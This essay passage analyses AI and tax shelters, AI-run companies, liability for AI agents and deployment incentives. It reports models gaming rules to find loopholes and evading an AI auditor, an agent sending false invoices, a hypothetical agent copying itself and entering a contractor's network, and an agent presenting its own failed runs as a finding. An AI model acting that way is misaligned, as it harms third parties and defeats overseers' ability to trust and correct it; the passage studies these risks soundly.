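Blair-Stanek and colleagues write that tax-minimisation schemes cost the US government over $600 billion a year, which is far more than firms save through shelters. The figure comes from the IRS's projection of the 2022 tax gap, the difference between the tax that people and companies owe and what they pay. About $600 billion of that gap remains after late payments and enforcement. Much of the gap comes from individuals who fail to report income, for example from small businesses that take cash, and some comes from people who file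 correctly but can't pay. Corporate income tax accounts for less than a tenth of it.

The tax gap also leaves out some of the revenue lost to shelters. When a court upholds an arrangement, as it did for the exporters' retirement accounts, the taxpayer never owed the money, so it doesn't count as unpaid. For multinational companies, a more relevant figure is the revenue lost when they shift profits to low-tax countries. *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?* (Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles, 2025) cites an estimate that this loss equals about 10% of the corporate tax that governments collect worldwide.

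### Newer models and a cheaper test

Two studies from 2026 test related skills. Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law And Order*, asked recent models to fill in tax returns. GPT-6 got 38% entirely right using the instructions alone and 66% with web search. They then had GPT-6 turn the official forms into a program, with a separate function for every box. Another program ran these functions on returns with known answers, and GPT-6 rewrote any function that gave a wrong result. The finished program got all 51 new returns right. Claude Opus 5.5 got 64% right with web search and between 85% and 95% with a program, depending on how it corrected its errors.

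This test required arithmetic and careful reading, and did not require models to invent anything. But it is relevant to shelters because a program that calculates the tax on any arrangement could serve as the kind of evaluator that AlphaEvolve relies on. A company could try 100,000 arrangements overnight and keep those with the lowest tax. The program would not check whether a judge would accept the company's entries on the tax form, so the search would tend to find strategies that reduce the calculated tax but fail in court.

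Fratrič and colleagues had already built a small search of this type. They translated some corporate and tax laws into rules that a computer can apply, then let a program set up subsidiaries in the United States, Germany, the Netherlands, Ireland and Bermuda. In their model, a company that owns a patent can charge a subsidiary 90% of the subsidiary's revenue for using it. A German subsidiary with revenue of $300 million could send $270 million abroad and keep $30 million. At a tax rate of 30%, its German tax would drop from $90 million to $9 million.

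The program generated many ways to organise the same business, and the researchers ranked them by profit after tax. The profits clustered at distinct levels, although sales were the same in each case and a neutral tax system would have produced almost equal profits. The most profitable group relied on two provisions of Dutch tax law that form part of the "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich", a scheme companies used for about 20 years. The program rediscovered a famous loophole in a small set of laws that people had chosen, so it is uncertain how well the method would work on a whole tax code.

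The other 2026 study, *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, is closer to invention. Liu, Mou and colleagues recreated 32 real regulations as they stood before the authorities closed their loopholes. They trained a small open model, Qwen3-30B, by rewarding it for good results under each set of rules, without telling it to look for loopholes. The model rediscovered 61% of the loopholes that the authorities had later closed.

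The 61% is impressive for a small model, but the training accounts for only part of it. Without the training, the same model found 54% when it made many attempts. The old loopholes were also public knowledge, so Qwen may have memorized some of them, as language models do with old share prices. And the rules came from fields such as finance, healthcare and immigration, so the 61% doesn't measure how well the model finds tax loopholes.

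For an owner, the more worrying result is that the model looked for loopholes at all. A company that tells an agent to maximise profit after tax may get an aggressive tax strategy that nobody asked for. Liu and colleagues found that models' safeguards respond mainly to openly harmful requests and rarely to a harmless-sounding goal. Someone at the company would therefore have to notice that a routine-looking transfer to a trust was a tax shelter.

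### An AI planner against an AI auditor

In the same experiment, each successful exploit led to a new rule banning it, but the model kept finding others that were subtler and harder to detect. Bhattacharya (2025) studied a similar contest over tax in *Discovering and Detecting Tax Avoidance Using Natural Language Processing and Coevolutionary Algorithms*, a thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

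A known shelter called iBOB passes an asset through linked partnerships to inflate the asset's basis. If an asset cost $100, its basis starts at $100, and selling it for $200 produces a taxable gain of $100. If the partnerships raise the basis to $200 before the sale, there is no taxable gain.

Two language-model agents compete in the simulation. The planner proposes chains of transactions and does better when those chains reduce both tax and suspicion. The auditor proposes patterns that might reveal a shelter and does better when those patterns catch the planner. For example, the auditor might learn to flag any asset that passes through two partnerships with the same owner. The planner could respond by adding a third partnership, or by having a relative own one of them, until the auditor adapts again.

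The planner regularly rediscovered iBOB and found versions that worked better than the known ones. The auditor's patterns became more precise in response. The simulation alternated between periods of more avoidance and periods of more enforcement.

A real auditor would be at a greater disadvantage. The IRS sees a transaction only when the taxpayer files a return, often more than a year later, and it audits a small share of returns. If a company can change its shelter every year and the IRS needs three years to recognise a new pattern, the company will always be using a version the IRS can't yet recognise. But the IRS can collect tax for earlier years, which the company has to consider before it starts.

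### Do firms or tax authorities gain more?

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by the US Congress's auditors, counted 126 active uses of AI at the IRS in June 2025, up from ten in 2022. Of these, 43 dealt with tax compliance and fraud, and 18 of the 43 were in operation. They typically give each tax return or report of fraud a risk score, and an official decides whether to investigate. FedScoop's *IRS ramps up AI use amid staff cuts, Treasury inventory shows* found only two working tools that help fight fraud in Treasury's public list of January 2026, but agencies may leave sensitive uses off that list.

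These systems learn from past returns and audits, so they recognise old shelters better than new ones. A tax authority could also use AI to read the law itself, as Shelter Check would. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) presents a system that points out inconsistencies in tax law to the people drafting it. Blair-Stanek and colleagues have given all 36 of their strategies to IRS researchers but published only five, to avoid helping taxpayers use them.

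The IRS has lost many of the people it would need to act on what AI finds. Its workforce fell from about 103,000 to 77,000 between January and May 2025, according to PYMNTS's *IRS Expands AI Use as Staffing Gaps Raise Risk* (2026). GAO reports that the agency's research unit lost 63 employees who had worked on AI, and that the team overseeing AI lost more than three quarters of its staff. One official said the IRS might never use a model for choosing which returns to audit, because there may be nobody to do the audits. Fewer audits will also leave the agency with less data for training its models.

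There is less evidence from the private sector. Thomson Reuters' *Ready to Advise strategies* lists the tax-saving ideas that its software offers to accountants, including well-known methods such as making gifts to relatives. Scott Shapiro, who teaches at Yale, has a company that goes further by translating the tax rules for employee benefit plans into formal logic and analysing them with theorem-proving software, according to *Continuing Legal Education Written Materials*. In *Posting Through the Singularity*, Shapiro (2026) argues that machines can find loopholes before lawyers do. A firm with a valuable AI-invented shelter would keep it secret, so published examples are a poor guide to how many exist.

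Many people who take tax ideas from AI probably end up worse off. Farris (2026), in *AI is creating a new class of tax liability*, writes that accountants now have to talk clients out of AI-generated fictions before these lead to an audit. Bad tax ideas from AI hurt small businesses most, since a large company can pay a lawyer to separate the good idea from the bad ones.

The forum post *Can we rely on law* argues that governments could have the advantage if they used AI well, because they write the rules, can draft them in private with the best models and can include broad standards that cover schemes nobody has thought of yet. But it predicts that private actors will have the advantage if legal systems stay as they are, because companies adopt new tools faster and legislation takes a long time. Judges must also apply broad standards case by case, which becomes slow if AI lets thousands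 of firms each try a different scheme.

At present, large firms probably gain more than the IRS does. A firm needs only one good strategy and keeps the whole saving, while the IRS has to find many strategies with a shrinking staff. This advantage depends more on audits and the speed of legislation than on the quality of either side's AI. A government that checked its draft tax laws and hired more auditors could remove much of the advantage, even if companies had equally good models.

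### The tax advantage of replacing staff

Firms also have a tax reason to adopt AI that doesn't depend on finding shelters, because the United States taxes labour more heavily than software and equipment. *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) estimates an effective tax rate of more than 25% on labour, compared with about 10% on software and equipment for much of the 2010s and about 5% after the 2017 tax law. These rates combine taxes on the firm with those on the worker or investor.

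The difference in tax rates can make a firm automate a job that a person would do for less. Suppose a worker will do the job for $60,000 a year after tax, and a machine that does it equally well costs $70,000 a year before tax. Without taxes, the firm would hire the worker. With a 25% tax on labour, the worker costs the firm $60,000 / 0.75 = $80,000. With a 5% tax, the machine costs at most $70,000 / 0.95, or about $73,700. The firm buys the machine and saves about $6,300, although the economy spends $10,000 more for the same work. A tax shelter mainly moves money from the treasury to the firm, but automating this job also wastes resources.

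Much of the advantage in 2017 came from a rule that let firms deduct the full cost of equipment in the year they bought it. The rule began to expire in 2023, and by the start of 2025 the immediate deduction had fallen to 40%. The US tax law of July 2025 restored the full deduction permanently. It also let firms immediately deduct the cost of developing software in the United States, instead of over five years. The estimate of about 5% is therefore a reasonable guide again, though not an exact one.

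An immediate deduction is worth only a little more than one spread over several years. If a firm buys $100,000 of equipment and pays 21% corporate tax, deducting the full price immediately saves it $21,000 in the first year. Spreading the deduction evenly over five years saves the same total, but because the savings come later, they are worth about $19,100 today at 5% interest. The immediate deduction is therefore worth a one-time extra $1,900. Payroll tax is a larger expense, since an employer pays 7.65% on most wages, or $7,650 every year on a salary of $100,000.

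Most firms rent AI instead of buying it, so the new deduction hardly affects them. They could already deduct a monthly AI fee immediately, just as they deduct wages. Unlike wages, the fee carries no payroll tax. Andon Market's AI costs about $48,000 a year, and a manager paid the same amount would cost the shop another $3,672 in payroll tax. The AI company pays tax on its own profits and staff, though, and passes some of that on in its prices.

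The tax on labour is also less of a burden than the rate suggests, because part of it pays for the worker's pension. The 2025 law also lowered income tax on some tips and overtime pay until 2028. Even so, a gap between the taxes on labour and capital remains. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo estimated that taxing both at the best rates for the economy would raise employment by about 4%. Their estimate predates AI agents that can do office work. If such agents can replace workers in many more jobs, the same gap could affect many more hiring decisions.

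## Can a company have no human in charge?

Firms can save tax by using AI to replace managers as well as clerks, but an American corporation cannot replace its directors. Delaware, where most large US companies are incorporated, requires every director to be a natural person, meaning a human. Fagan notes that the same rule applies throughout the United States, and a British company needs at least one human director. Skyfall can call Steve a chief executive, but a corporation's directors remain responsible for what such an executive does.

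### What directors risk by following an AI

Directors owe their company a duty of care, which includes informing themselves before they decide. In 1985 Delaware's Supreme Court found the directors of Trans Union, a railcar leasing company, grossly negligent for approving its sale after a two-hour meeting without a proper valuation. A board that bought a company for $50 million on an AI's advice, without asking how the AI had valued it, would be in a similar position.

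The directors might still pay nothing, because after the Trans Union case Delaware let companies exempt directors from damages for careless decisions, and most large companies have done so. Delaware law also protects directors who rely in good faith on experts they have chosen with reasonable care. But the statute refers to officers, employees and other persons, so it may not cover advice from an AI. Directors would be safer if a qualified employee checked the advice first.

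The exemption does not cover bad faith, which can include a failure of oversight. Since the Caremark case of 1996, Delaware directors have had to make a good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious problems to them, and to act on its warnings. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court let shareholders sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose products had caused a deadly listeria outbreak, because the board allegedly had no system for monitoring food safety. Shareholders rarely win such cases, but a board that gave an AI control of the company's bank account and arranged no reports on its payments would risk a similar lawsuit.

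Fagan expects this duty to shrink. Once an AI does a job better than human specialists, directors might only need to check that it stays better, for example by making sure someone has updated the software. That check seems inadequate for an agent whose behaviour can change with its targets, as GPT-5.4's did when Ling and colleagues raised the return it had to earn. Katja Langenbucher, a legal scholar whom Fagan cites, argues that boards must keep some discretion to overrule the AI.

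Directors owe these duties to the company and its shareholders. If the company's AI bills a stranger for work it never did, the stranger generally can't sue the directors for poor oversight and has to sue the company instead.

### Bayern's company with no members

A limited liability company (LLC) is a more flexible kind of firm that needs no board. Its owners, called members, can lose what they invested but do not owe the company's debts. They set most of its internal rules in a private contract, the operating agreement.

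The legal scholar Shawn Bayern, in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), suggested that software could use an LLC to do business on its own account. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out four steps:

1. A founder registers an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder writes an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a particular program decides.
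3. The founder transfers the program and the computers it needs to the company.
4. The founder withdraws, which leaves the company with no members.

The program can now own property, sign contracts and go to court in the company's name. It needn't be intelligent, and a simple program that brokers online storage would do, provided the founder had hired a lawyer in advance, because a company that ignores a lawsuit loses by default. A founder might want this arrangement for a fund that pays a prize to anyone who submits a correct mathematical proof. Because the company would have no members, nobody could later change the rules or take the money.

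The most direct objection is that the law dissolves such companies. Under a model statute that many states have adopted in some form, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern replies that the operating agreement can change this default. The statute lists the grounds for dissolution that an agreement cannot change, and the 90-day rule is not among them. Even a dissolved company continues to exist while it settles its affairs, which can take years.

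New York allows 180 days, or another period set in the operating agreement, for the last member's representative to step in. An agreement could in theory set the period at 500 years, but the delay exists so that someone can take over the company, and a judge might refuse to let a founder use it to prevent that.

An operating agreement that defers to software might also be too vague to enforce. Bayern answers that courts enforce much vaguer contracts, and that the founder can make this one as precise as necessary.

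Scherer (2018), in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*, objects to the whole idea, relying largely on definitions, according to Bayern. New York defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons", so on this argument a company without members would no longer be an LLC. Bayern points out that this definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that the same statute lets a company survive for a time without members. Virginia lets people create an LLC with no members and sets no default deadline for adding a member.

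Bayern is persuasive on the definitions, but Virginia's rule is weaker support than it looks. Lawyers use it to create "shelf" companies before a client needs them. A legislature that allows a company to have no owner at first has not necessarily agreed that a company may trade indefinitely without one.

Scherer argues more broadly that courts would find the result absurd. Bayern asks what a court would then do. Suppose a robot's LLC buys a house for $350,000, and eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours find out that a robot controls the company. They have suffered no obvious legal wrong, and it would be unfair to give the house back to a seller who has already received the full price.

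That is a good argument against cancelling the sale, but a court could let the sale stand and still close the company. The court would then sell the house, pay any creditors and, because the company has no members, have to decide who gets the rest. Fagan (2026) is still unsure whether a memberless company would be lawful after 90 days.

A founder could avoid the question by creating two LLCs that own each other, so that each has a member. Or the founder could pay 1,000 strangers a small sum each to become members, require 990 votes for any change, and pay 20 of the members to always vote no. At most 980 members would then vote for a change, so the program would stay in control.

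One permissive state would be enough for any of these methods, because American courts settle questions about a company's internal organisation under the law of the state where it was formed. In a post on a University of Oxford law blog, Bayern (2019) therefore concluded that only a fundamental overhaul of business law could prevent autonomous companies. Reyes (2021), in *Autonomous Corporate Personhood*, reports that several states had changed their laws to accommodate businesses that run entirely on computer code.

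### Assets, but nobody to punish

LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, accepts that Bayern's method works and considers it dangerous. The paper's "algorithmic entities" are companies and other legal entities with no human controller. Their greatest advantage over human-run firms would be in crime, because a program cannot be arrested or deterred by the threat of prison. Such an entity could, for example, match hired killers with customers and launder its fees through a chain of anonymous companies.

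LoPucki doubts that governments could stop this. Companies can quickly switch to another state's or country's law, and states that earn fees from registering them have little reason to impose strict rules. Most US states don't know who controls the companies they register. Congress tried to fix this with a law requiring small companies to report their owners to the Treasury, but in 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

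A court can seize the money of a company run by a program, and a program that can't pay for computing stops running. So LoPucki goes too far in calling these entities "impossible to punish". But it is difficult to find the money in time. Suppose a program collects $1 million through false invoices and moves $990,000 to other companies it controls. Its victims win in court but find only $10,000. A human fraudster can hide money just as well, but may still go to prison.

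LoPucki also relied on commentators who thought that AI as advanced as the champion Go programs of the time could run profitable businesses. All 15 businesses that Andon Labs' agents started in November 2026 lost money, so an honest memberless company would probably run out of cash before it became a threat. Fraud may require less skill, since it doesn't require a product that customers want.

### A registered company for AI agents

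LoPucki wanted to keep algorithms from controlling companies, but Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Count AIs* that AI agents should act through companies, because otherwise nobody may be able to tell which AI caused a given harm. In their example, a person asks an agent to speed up a slow internet connection. The agent makes 17 copies of itself and consults several other companies' models. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the agents no longer exist, and the others all report that they followed instructions.

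Arbel and colleagues propose an "A-corp", a company that AI agents run but identifiable people own. One agent would hold the company's main digital key and could issue limited permissions to others, such as a right to spend up to $100. A bank or supplier would check each permission against a public register before dealing with the agent. If something went wrong, investigators could trace the permission back to the company and its owner. The company could not argue that a subordinate agent had exceeded its orders, because the law would treat every action taken with the company's credentials as the company's own.

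This would also let courts influence the agents directly. An agent needs money and computing power to achieve almost any goal, so it has a reason to avoid fines. According to Arbel and colleagues, the agent with the main key would share control only with agents whose goals matched its own. A-corps that chose these agents badly would lose their money and disappear.

The vending tests support this only in part. Opus 4.8 turned down one price-fixing deal, apparently to avoid a penalty, as a firm that feared a fine might. But Claudius gave away its own money easily, and an agent like that may not take much care to avoid a fine. Bankruptcy removes bad A-corps only if their owners stop adding money, and the victims still bear the loss.

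An A-corp is easy to find, but it may not be able to pay for harm it causes. Suppose an A-corp with $10,000 controls a delivery vehicle that injures a pedestrian, who needs $500,000 for medical care. Arbel and colleagues would normally give the owners limited liability, so the pedestrian might get only $10,000, or 2% of the cost. Courts can make owners pay more if they underfunded the company, mixed its funds with their own or used it for fraud. An owner can also be liable for ordering or carelessly causing the harm. Limited liability also affects whether an owner deploys the agent at all.

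These exceptions help, but the pedestrian would have to prove that one of them applied. Unlike a customer, the pedestrian couldn't have refused to deal with a poorly funded A-corp. Arbel and colleagues say that if experience shows a need, lawmakers could make owners liable for more, or even for everything. Compulsory insurance, which most places already have for cars, would be a simpler way to make sure the pedestrian gets paid.

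They also want the law eventually to require agents that deal with the public to be registered, and suggest that a business that fails to check an agent's credentials might share liability for the harm the agent causes. Shared liability would sometimes give victims a second company to sue, but it wouldn't help a pedestrian hit by a properly registered vehicle.

### Who pays for an AI that nobody owns?

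Fagan uses old rules of property law to find an owner. Under the rule of accession, a new thing belongs to the owner of whatever it is closely connected to, as a calf belongs to the owner of the cow. Fagan imagines a company, Parent, whose AI has orders to make a profit. Without telling anyone, the AI sets up a second company, Orphan, to sell medical software based on Parent's discoveries. Parent would own Orphan and its profits, and could also be strictly liable for the AI's actions, meaning it would have to pay for harm even if it had not been careless.

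Someone harmed by Orphan could then claim against two companies, including the one that built the AI. This would protect victims better than an A-corp with limited liability, as long as Parent has money or insurance.

Accession doesn't help if nobody can trace the AI to its maker. If the AI is on a firm's private server, Fagan would usually give it to that firm. If it is in the cloud, it would belong to whoever first broke its encryption and took control, much as a wild animal belongs to the hunter who catches it. Laws against hacking would have to change to allow this. If capturing the AI would cost more than it is worth, the government or a charity could offer a bounty.

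Letting whoever captures an untraceable AI own it would create an owner who pays tax and answers for the AI's future actions, but past victims might still go unpaid. Suppose the AI is worth $50,000, costs $20,000 to capture and has caused $100,000 of harm. If the captor had to pay for that harm, they would lose $70,000, so nobody would try without a bounty of at least that much. Without that liability, somebody would capture the AI for a $30,000 profit and the victims would get nothing. A court could instead sell the AI, pay the captor's costs plus a reward, and give the victims the rest, which would be less than $30,000.

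### Who pays today

Currently, the person or company that uses an AI agent is usually legally responsible for what it does. *How to Sue a Robot* (Michalski, 2018) explains that nobody can sue a robot, because robots are property. *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (Bayern, 2017) quotes the Restatement, an influential summary of American agency law, which treats programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". If a program malfunctions unexpectedly, its user faces the same legal consequences as with any other tool.

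The Canadian chatbot case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), had the same result. The tribunal understood the airline to be arguing that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected that argument and awarded the customer, Jake Moffatt, about C$812, including interest and fees, even though another page of the airline's website gave the correct rule. The decision does not bind other courts. Even if the chatbot had been an A-corp with C$100 in its account, Air Canada would probably have had to pay, because the chatbot was speaking to customers on the airline's behalf.

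In later American cases, courts have considered whether the company that supplied the AI is also liable. Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, after more than 100 unsuccessful applications to employers that used it. In July 2024 a federal judge let Mobley's discrimination claims go ahead on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, but did not decide whether the software had discriminated. In 2025 a Georgia court rejected a defamation claim against OpenAI by the radio host Mark Walters, whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement. The journalist who received the false statement had not believed it, and the court found no negligence by OpenAI and no harm to Walters that it could compensate.

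The draft SAFE AI Act in the US Congress would make it easier to claim compensation from developers by making them liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. On 4 December 2026 it was still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law.

If developers were liable, victims would be more likely to get paid, because developers often have more money than the small firms that use their models. But a developer can't see how every customer has set up an agent. The Qwen model chose to send strangers false invoices, but Bottleneck Labs had set its goal and let it act without approval. If the developer alone were liable, the firm using the agent would have less reason to check what the agent sends.

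## Why a firm may deploy early even when the expected harm exceeds the gain

Liability rules determine how much of the possible harm a firm has to count when it considers using an AI agent. Suppose a payments company could let an agent decide which transfers to release. The agent would earn the company $10 million, but it has a 5% chance of failing badly, which would cost the company $50 million and other people $400 million.

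The company expects to gain $10 million − 0.05 × $50 million = $7.5 million. Society expects to lose $12.5 million, because the expected total harm is 0.05 × $450 million = $22.5 million and the gain is only $10 million. A company that looks only at its own accounts will therefore deploy the agent. It would do so at any chance of failure below 20%, while society benefits only if the chance is below about 2.2%.

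### A rival, full liability and bankruptcy

Now suppose that a rival is considering a similar agent. If the rival deploys it, the company gains $7.5 million by deploying too and loses $4 million of business by waiting, a difference of $11.5 million. This assumes that the company's agent still earns $10 million when both firms use one. If $4 million of each firm's gain is business taken from the other, society gains less and loses more than the firms' accounts show.

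The rival matters most when the agent is too risky even for its owner. At a 25% chance of failure, a company with no rival would expect to lose $2.5 million by deploying, so it would wait. But if it expects a rival to deploy, it would lose $4 million by waiting, so it deploys too. The rival reasons the same way, and both expect to lose $2.5 million. Both would be better off if both waited, but neither can be sure that the other will.

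If the company had to pay for all the harm, it would expect to lose $12.5 million by deploying, which is worse than losing $4 million to a rival, so it would wait. However, a company can pay only what it has. If it goes bankrupt once its losses reach $150 million, it expects to gain $10 million − 0.05 × $150 million = $2.5 million, so deploying is profitable again. Its own losses use up $50 million of that $150 million, so the victims get at most $100 million of the $400 million they lose.

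| What the firm loses if the agent fails | Firm's expected result | Deploys if the chance of failure is below | The same, if a rival deploys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own $50 million | +$7.5 million | 20% | 28% |
| All $450 million | −$12.5 million | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| Up to $150 million, then bankruptcy | +$2.5 million | 6.7% | 9.3% |

### How much testing the firm will pay for

In practice, a company often chooses between deploying now and deploying after more tests. Suppose the tests would cost $3 million and cut the chance of failure from 5% to 1%. They would reduce the expected harm to everyone by $18 million, and deployment would then benefit society by $2.5 million. But a company that pays only for its own loss would save just $2 million by testing, so it skips the tests.

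Liability can change this decision even when the company can't pay the damages in full. If the company has $150 million to lose, the tests save it $6 million, which is more than they cost. But if the delay also lets a rival take $4 million of business, the total cost of testing rises to $7 million and the company skips the tests again.

The company also has to estimate the chance of failure. If an agent gets through 14 realistic trials without a serious failure, the company can be 95% confident that the chance is below 20%. It would need 134 such trials to be equally confident that the chance is below 2.2%. A manager who stops after 14 may be acting sensibly for the shareholders.

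### A race in which everyone can lose

In the payments example most of the harm falls on outsiders. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, showed that competitors may take large risks even when a disaster would be as bad for them as for anyone else. Their model describes teams racing to build the first very powerful AI:

- Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ. It chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
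- The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. When μ is high, skill matters more than cutting corners.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each other team, where e is "enmity", or how much a team minds losing. A disaster is worth 0 to all of them.

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But with probability 1/n the team would have won anyway, and then the reduction only makes a disaster more likely by ε. The expected gain equals the expected loss when s × e/μ = 1/n, which gives s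 = μ/(e × n). With five teams, μ = 2 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%.

The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derived give these chances of disaster for μ = 2 and e = 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

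This race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their own and each other's capability. A team that knows it is weak takes fewer precautions to keep up, and if all the teams happen to be weak, one of these careless teams wins. When everyone's capability is public, a leader who is far ahead can be careful without losing, but two teams that know they are almost level both take fewer precautions. With five teams, this knowledge affects the danger much less than the number of competitors does.

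Reducing enmity (e) from 1 to 0.5 cuts the chance of disaster with five uninformed teams from 60% to 20%. Adding teams can also reduce the risk in one case, when skill matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. This is because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

These percentages follow from the units in the model and are not forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that they left out unequal enmity, uncertainty about rivals' safety levels and any gradual development of the race. The model also has a single winner, which may suit the race to build a uniquely powerful AI but does not suit AI-run shops, since a town can have several.

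Precautions in the model always slow a team down, which is a more serious problem when applying it to ordinary firms. In Anthropic's office shop, making the agent check prices before it quoted them was both safer and more profitable. The race in the model also happens only once. Firms that compete for years and can inspect each other's precautions might stay careful because each knows the other would respond if it stopped, just as two petrol stations might keep their prices high because each knows the other would respond to a cut.

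Firms can also compete through the goals they give their agents. Hadfield and Koh point out that a negotiator who is less desperate for a deal often gets a better one, and that an AI agent can be made as stubborn as its owner chooses. Suppose a sale would create $100 of value for the buyer and seller to divide. If each side tells its agent to refuse any share below $60, there is no sale and both lose out. Hadfield and Koh call this kind of outcome a possible "race to the bottom".

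### How many firms use AI

Most firms are not rushing to hand decisions to AI, so these incentives can't be the only factor. Official US surveys show steady growth in AI use. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 17% and 20% of businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026. The share was about 40% in the information sector, 34% in finance and insurance and only 14% in retail. Later Census figures show that 22% of all businesses used AI in August. Among those with 250 or more employees, the share rose from 33% in January to 42% in August.

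Older figures aren't comparable with current ones. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that until November 2025 the survey covered only AI used in producing goods or services, while it now covers AI used in any business function.

The surveys also count a shop that drafts its advertisements with a chatbot the same as one that lets an agent set wages. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, reports that 57% of firms using AI did so in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Two thirds of the firms using AI relied on it only to help people with their tasks, so AI did more than that in well under a tenth of all firms. Only 2% of firms had cut jobs because of AI.

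Firms that used AI more widely also performed better commercially. This may be partly because successful firms have more money to spend on AI. According to TechInformed's report on a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper, early adopters' reasons for using AI did not consistently match what later happened in their industries. A company that can't predict its gain may deploy an agent that loses money or leave a profitable one unused.

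If the bankruptcy argument is right, small firms should be the most willing to deploy early, since they have the least to lose. In the Census data, however, the smallest firms use AI least. This is weak evidence against the argument, because a large company has more departments that might use AI, and few firms of any size have delegated decisions that could cause $400 million of harm.

### The gain is often missing

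Many firms hold back because the agent would not earn them anything. If the payments company's gain were $2 million instead of $10 million, it would expect to lose money even if it paid only for its own losses. All 15 businesses that Andon Labs' agents started in November 2026 lost money.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested whether AI could do the jobs of Epoch AI's employees. Epoch gave models tasks such as designing graphics and planning research, and marked the results by the standards it applies to staff. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over to AI. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if a person had submitted it.

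In one experiment Astra set a limit on text so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. The newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra also fell short of the employee standard, as did four other models, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

A firm may still be tempted to use an AI whose work falls below that standard. Suppose a report costs $200 from an employee and $20 from an AI, and checking and correcting the AI's version costs another $100. Using the AI saves the firm $80 with the check and $180 without it. If the client bears the cost of most mistakes, the firm has a reason to skip the check.

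A firm could also overestimate the AI by asking another AI to judge it. In the Remote Labor Index, a test of 240 real freelance projects, human evaluators found that the best agent matched professional work on 16.1% of projects, up from 2.5% less than eight months earlier. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that AI judges gave GPT-5.5 a score almost three times too high.

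The increase from 2.5% to 16.1% suggests that poor quality won't hold firms back for long. Epoch has already begun to automate one task, making basic charts. Price is also an obstacle, and *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 costs too much to be worth using for many tasks. As models get better and cheaper, more firms will face the choice in the payments example, where the gain is real and most of the harm falls on others.

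### Which risks large companies mention

*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) indirectly tests whether companies pay more attention to harm they would suffer themselves than to harm others would suffer. The researchers searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies for 24 kinds of AI risk. Of the top 100 companies, 32 acknowledged none of these risks. The researchers estimate that 62% of the top 1,000 also acknowledged none.

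They then compared the results with the judgements of 272 experts. Companies were more likely to mention a risk if experts thought their sector was vulnerable to it. Among the top 100 companies, each extra point on a five-point vulnerability scale raised the chance of a mention by about seven percentage points. But companies that experts held most responsible for dealing with a risk were no more likely to mention it. One would expect this pattern if companies mainly count their own losses.

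None of the top 100 companies mentioned "competitive dynamics", the danger that a race leads to unsafe AI. Saeri and colleagues define this as a race between AI developers or states, so the omission means little for most of the companies, such as supermarkets. It is more significant for the 13 that develop general-purpose AI, including Google's parent company and Meta.

A company's public documents may leave out risks it manages and mention others it does nothing about. The sample excludes OpenAI and Anthropic because their shares were not publicly traded.

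### Insurance, regulation and reputation

Insurance could slow deployment by making the company pay for the risk in advance. An insurer that covered all $400 million of harm to outsiders would have to charge the payments company at least $20 million, twice what the agent earns. The company would then either wait or make the agent safer to get a lower premium.

No insurer sells enough cover for the largest risks. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that Munich Re, a company that insures other insurers, offers a policy that covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. Insurers often test a model in simulations before they cover it, so even a small policy often means that someone outside the firm has checked the model.

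But a company that might go bankrupt has little reason to buy such a policy. At a 5% risk, $50 million of cover costs at least $2.5 million, which wipes out the company's expected gain of $2.5 million. If the agent fails, the company still loses its whole $150 million, and the insurer's money goes to the victims. Insurance will therefore restrain such companies only if the law, a lender or a large customer requires it.

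Ordinary business insurance policies are also becoming narrower. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* describes standard clauses that let insurers exclude injury and property damage caused by generative AI from general liability cover. Such an exclusion gives a rich company a reason to be careful, because it would have to pay any claim itself, but a nearly bankrupt company has little to pay with, so the exclusion mostly means that its victims go unpaid.

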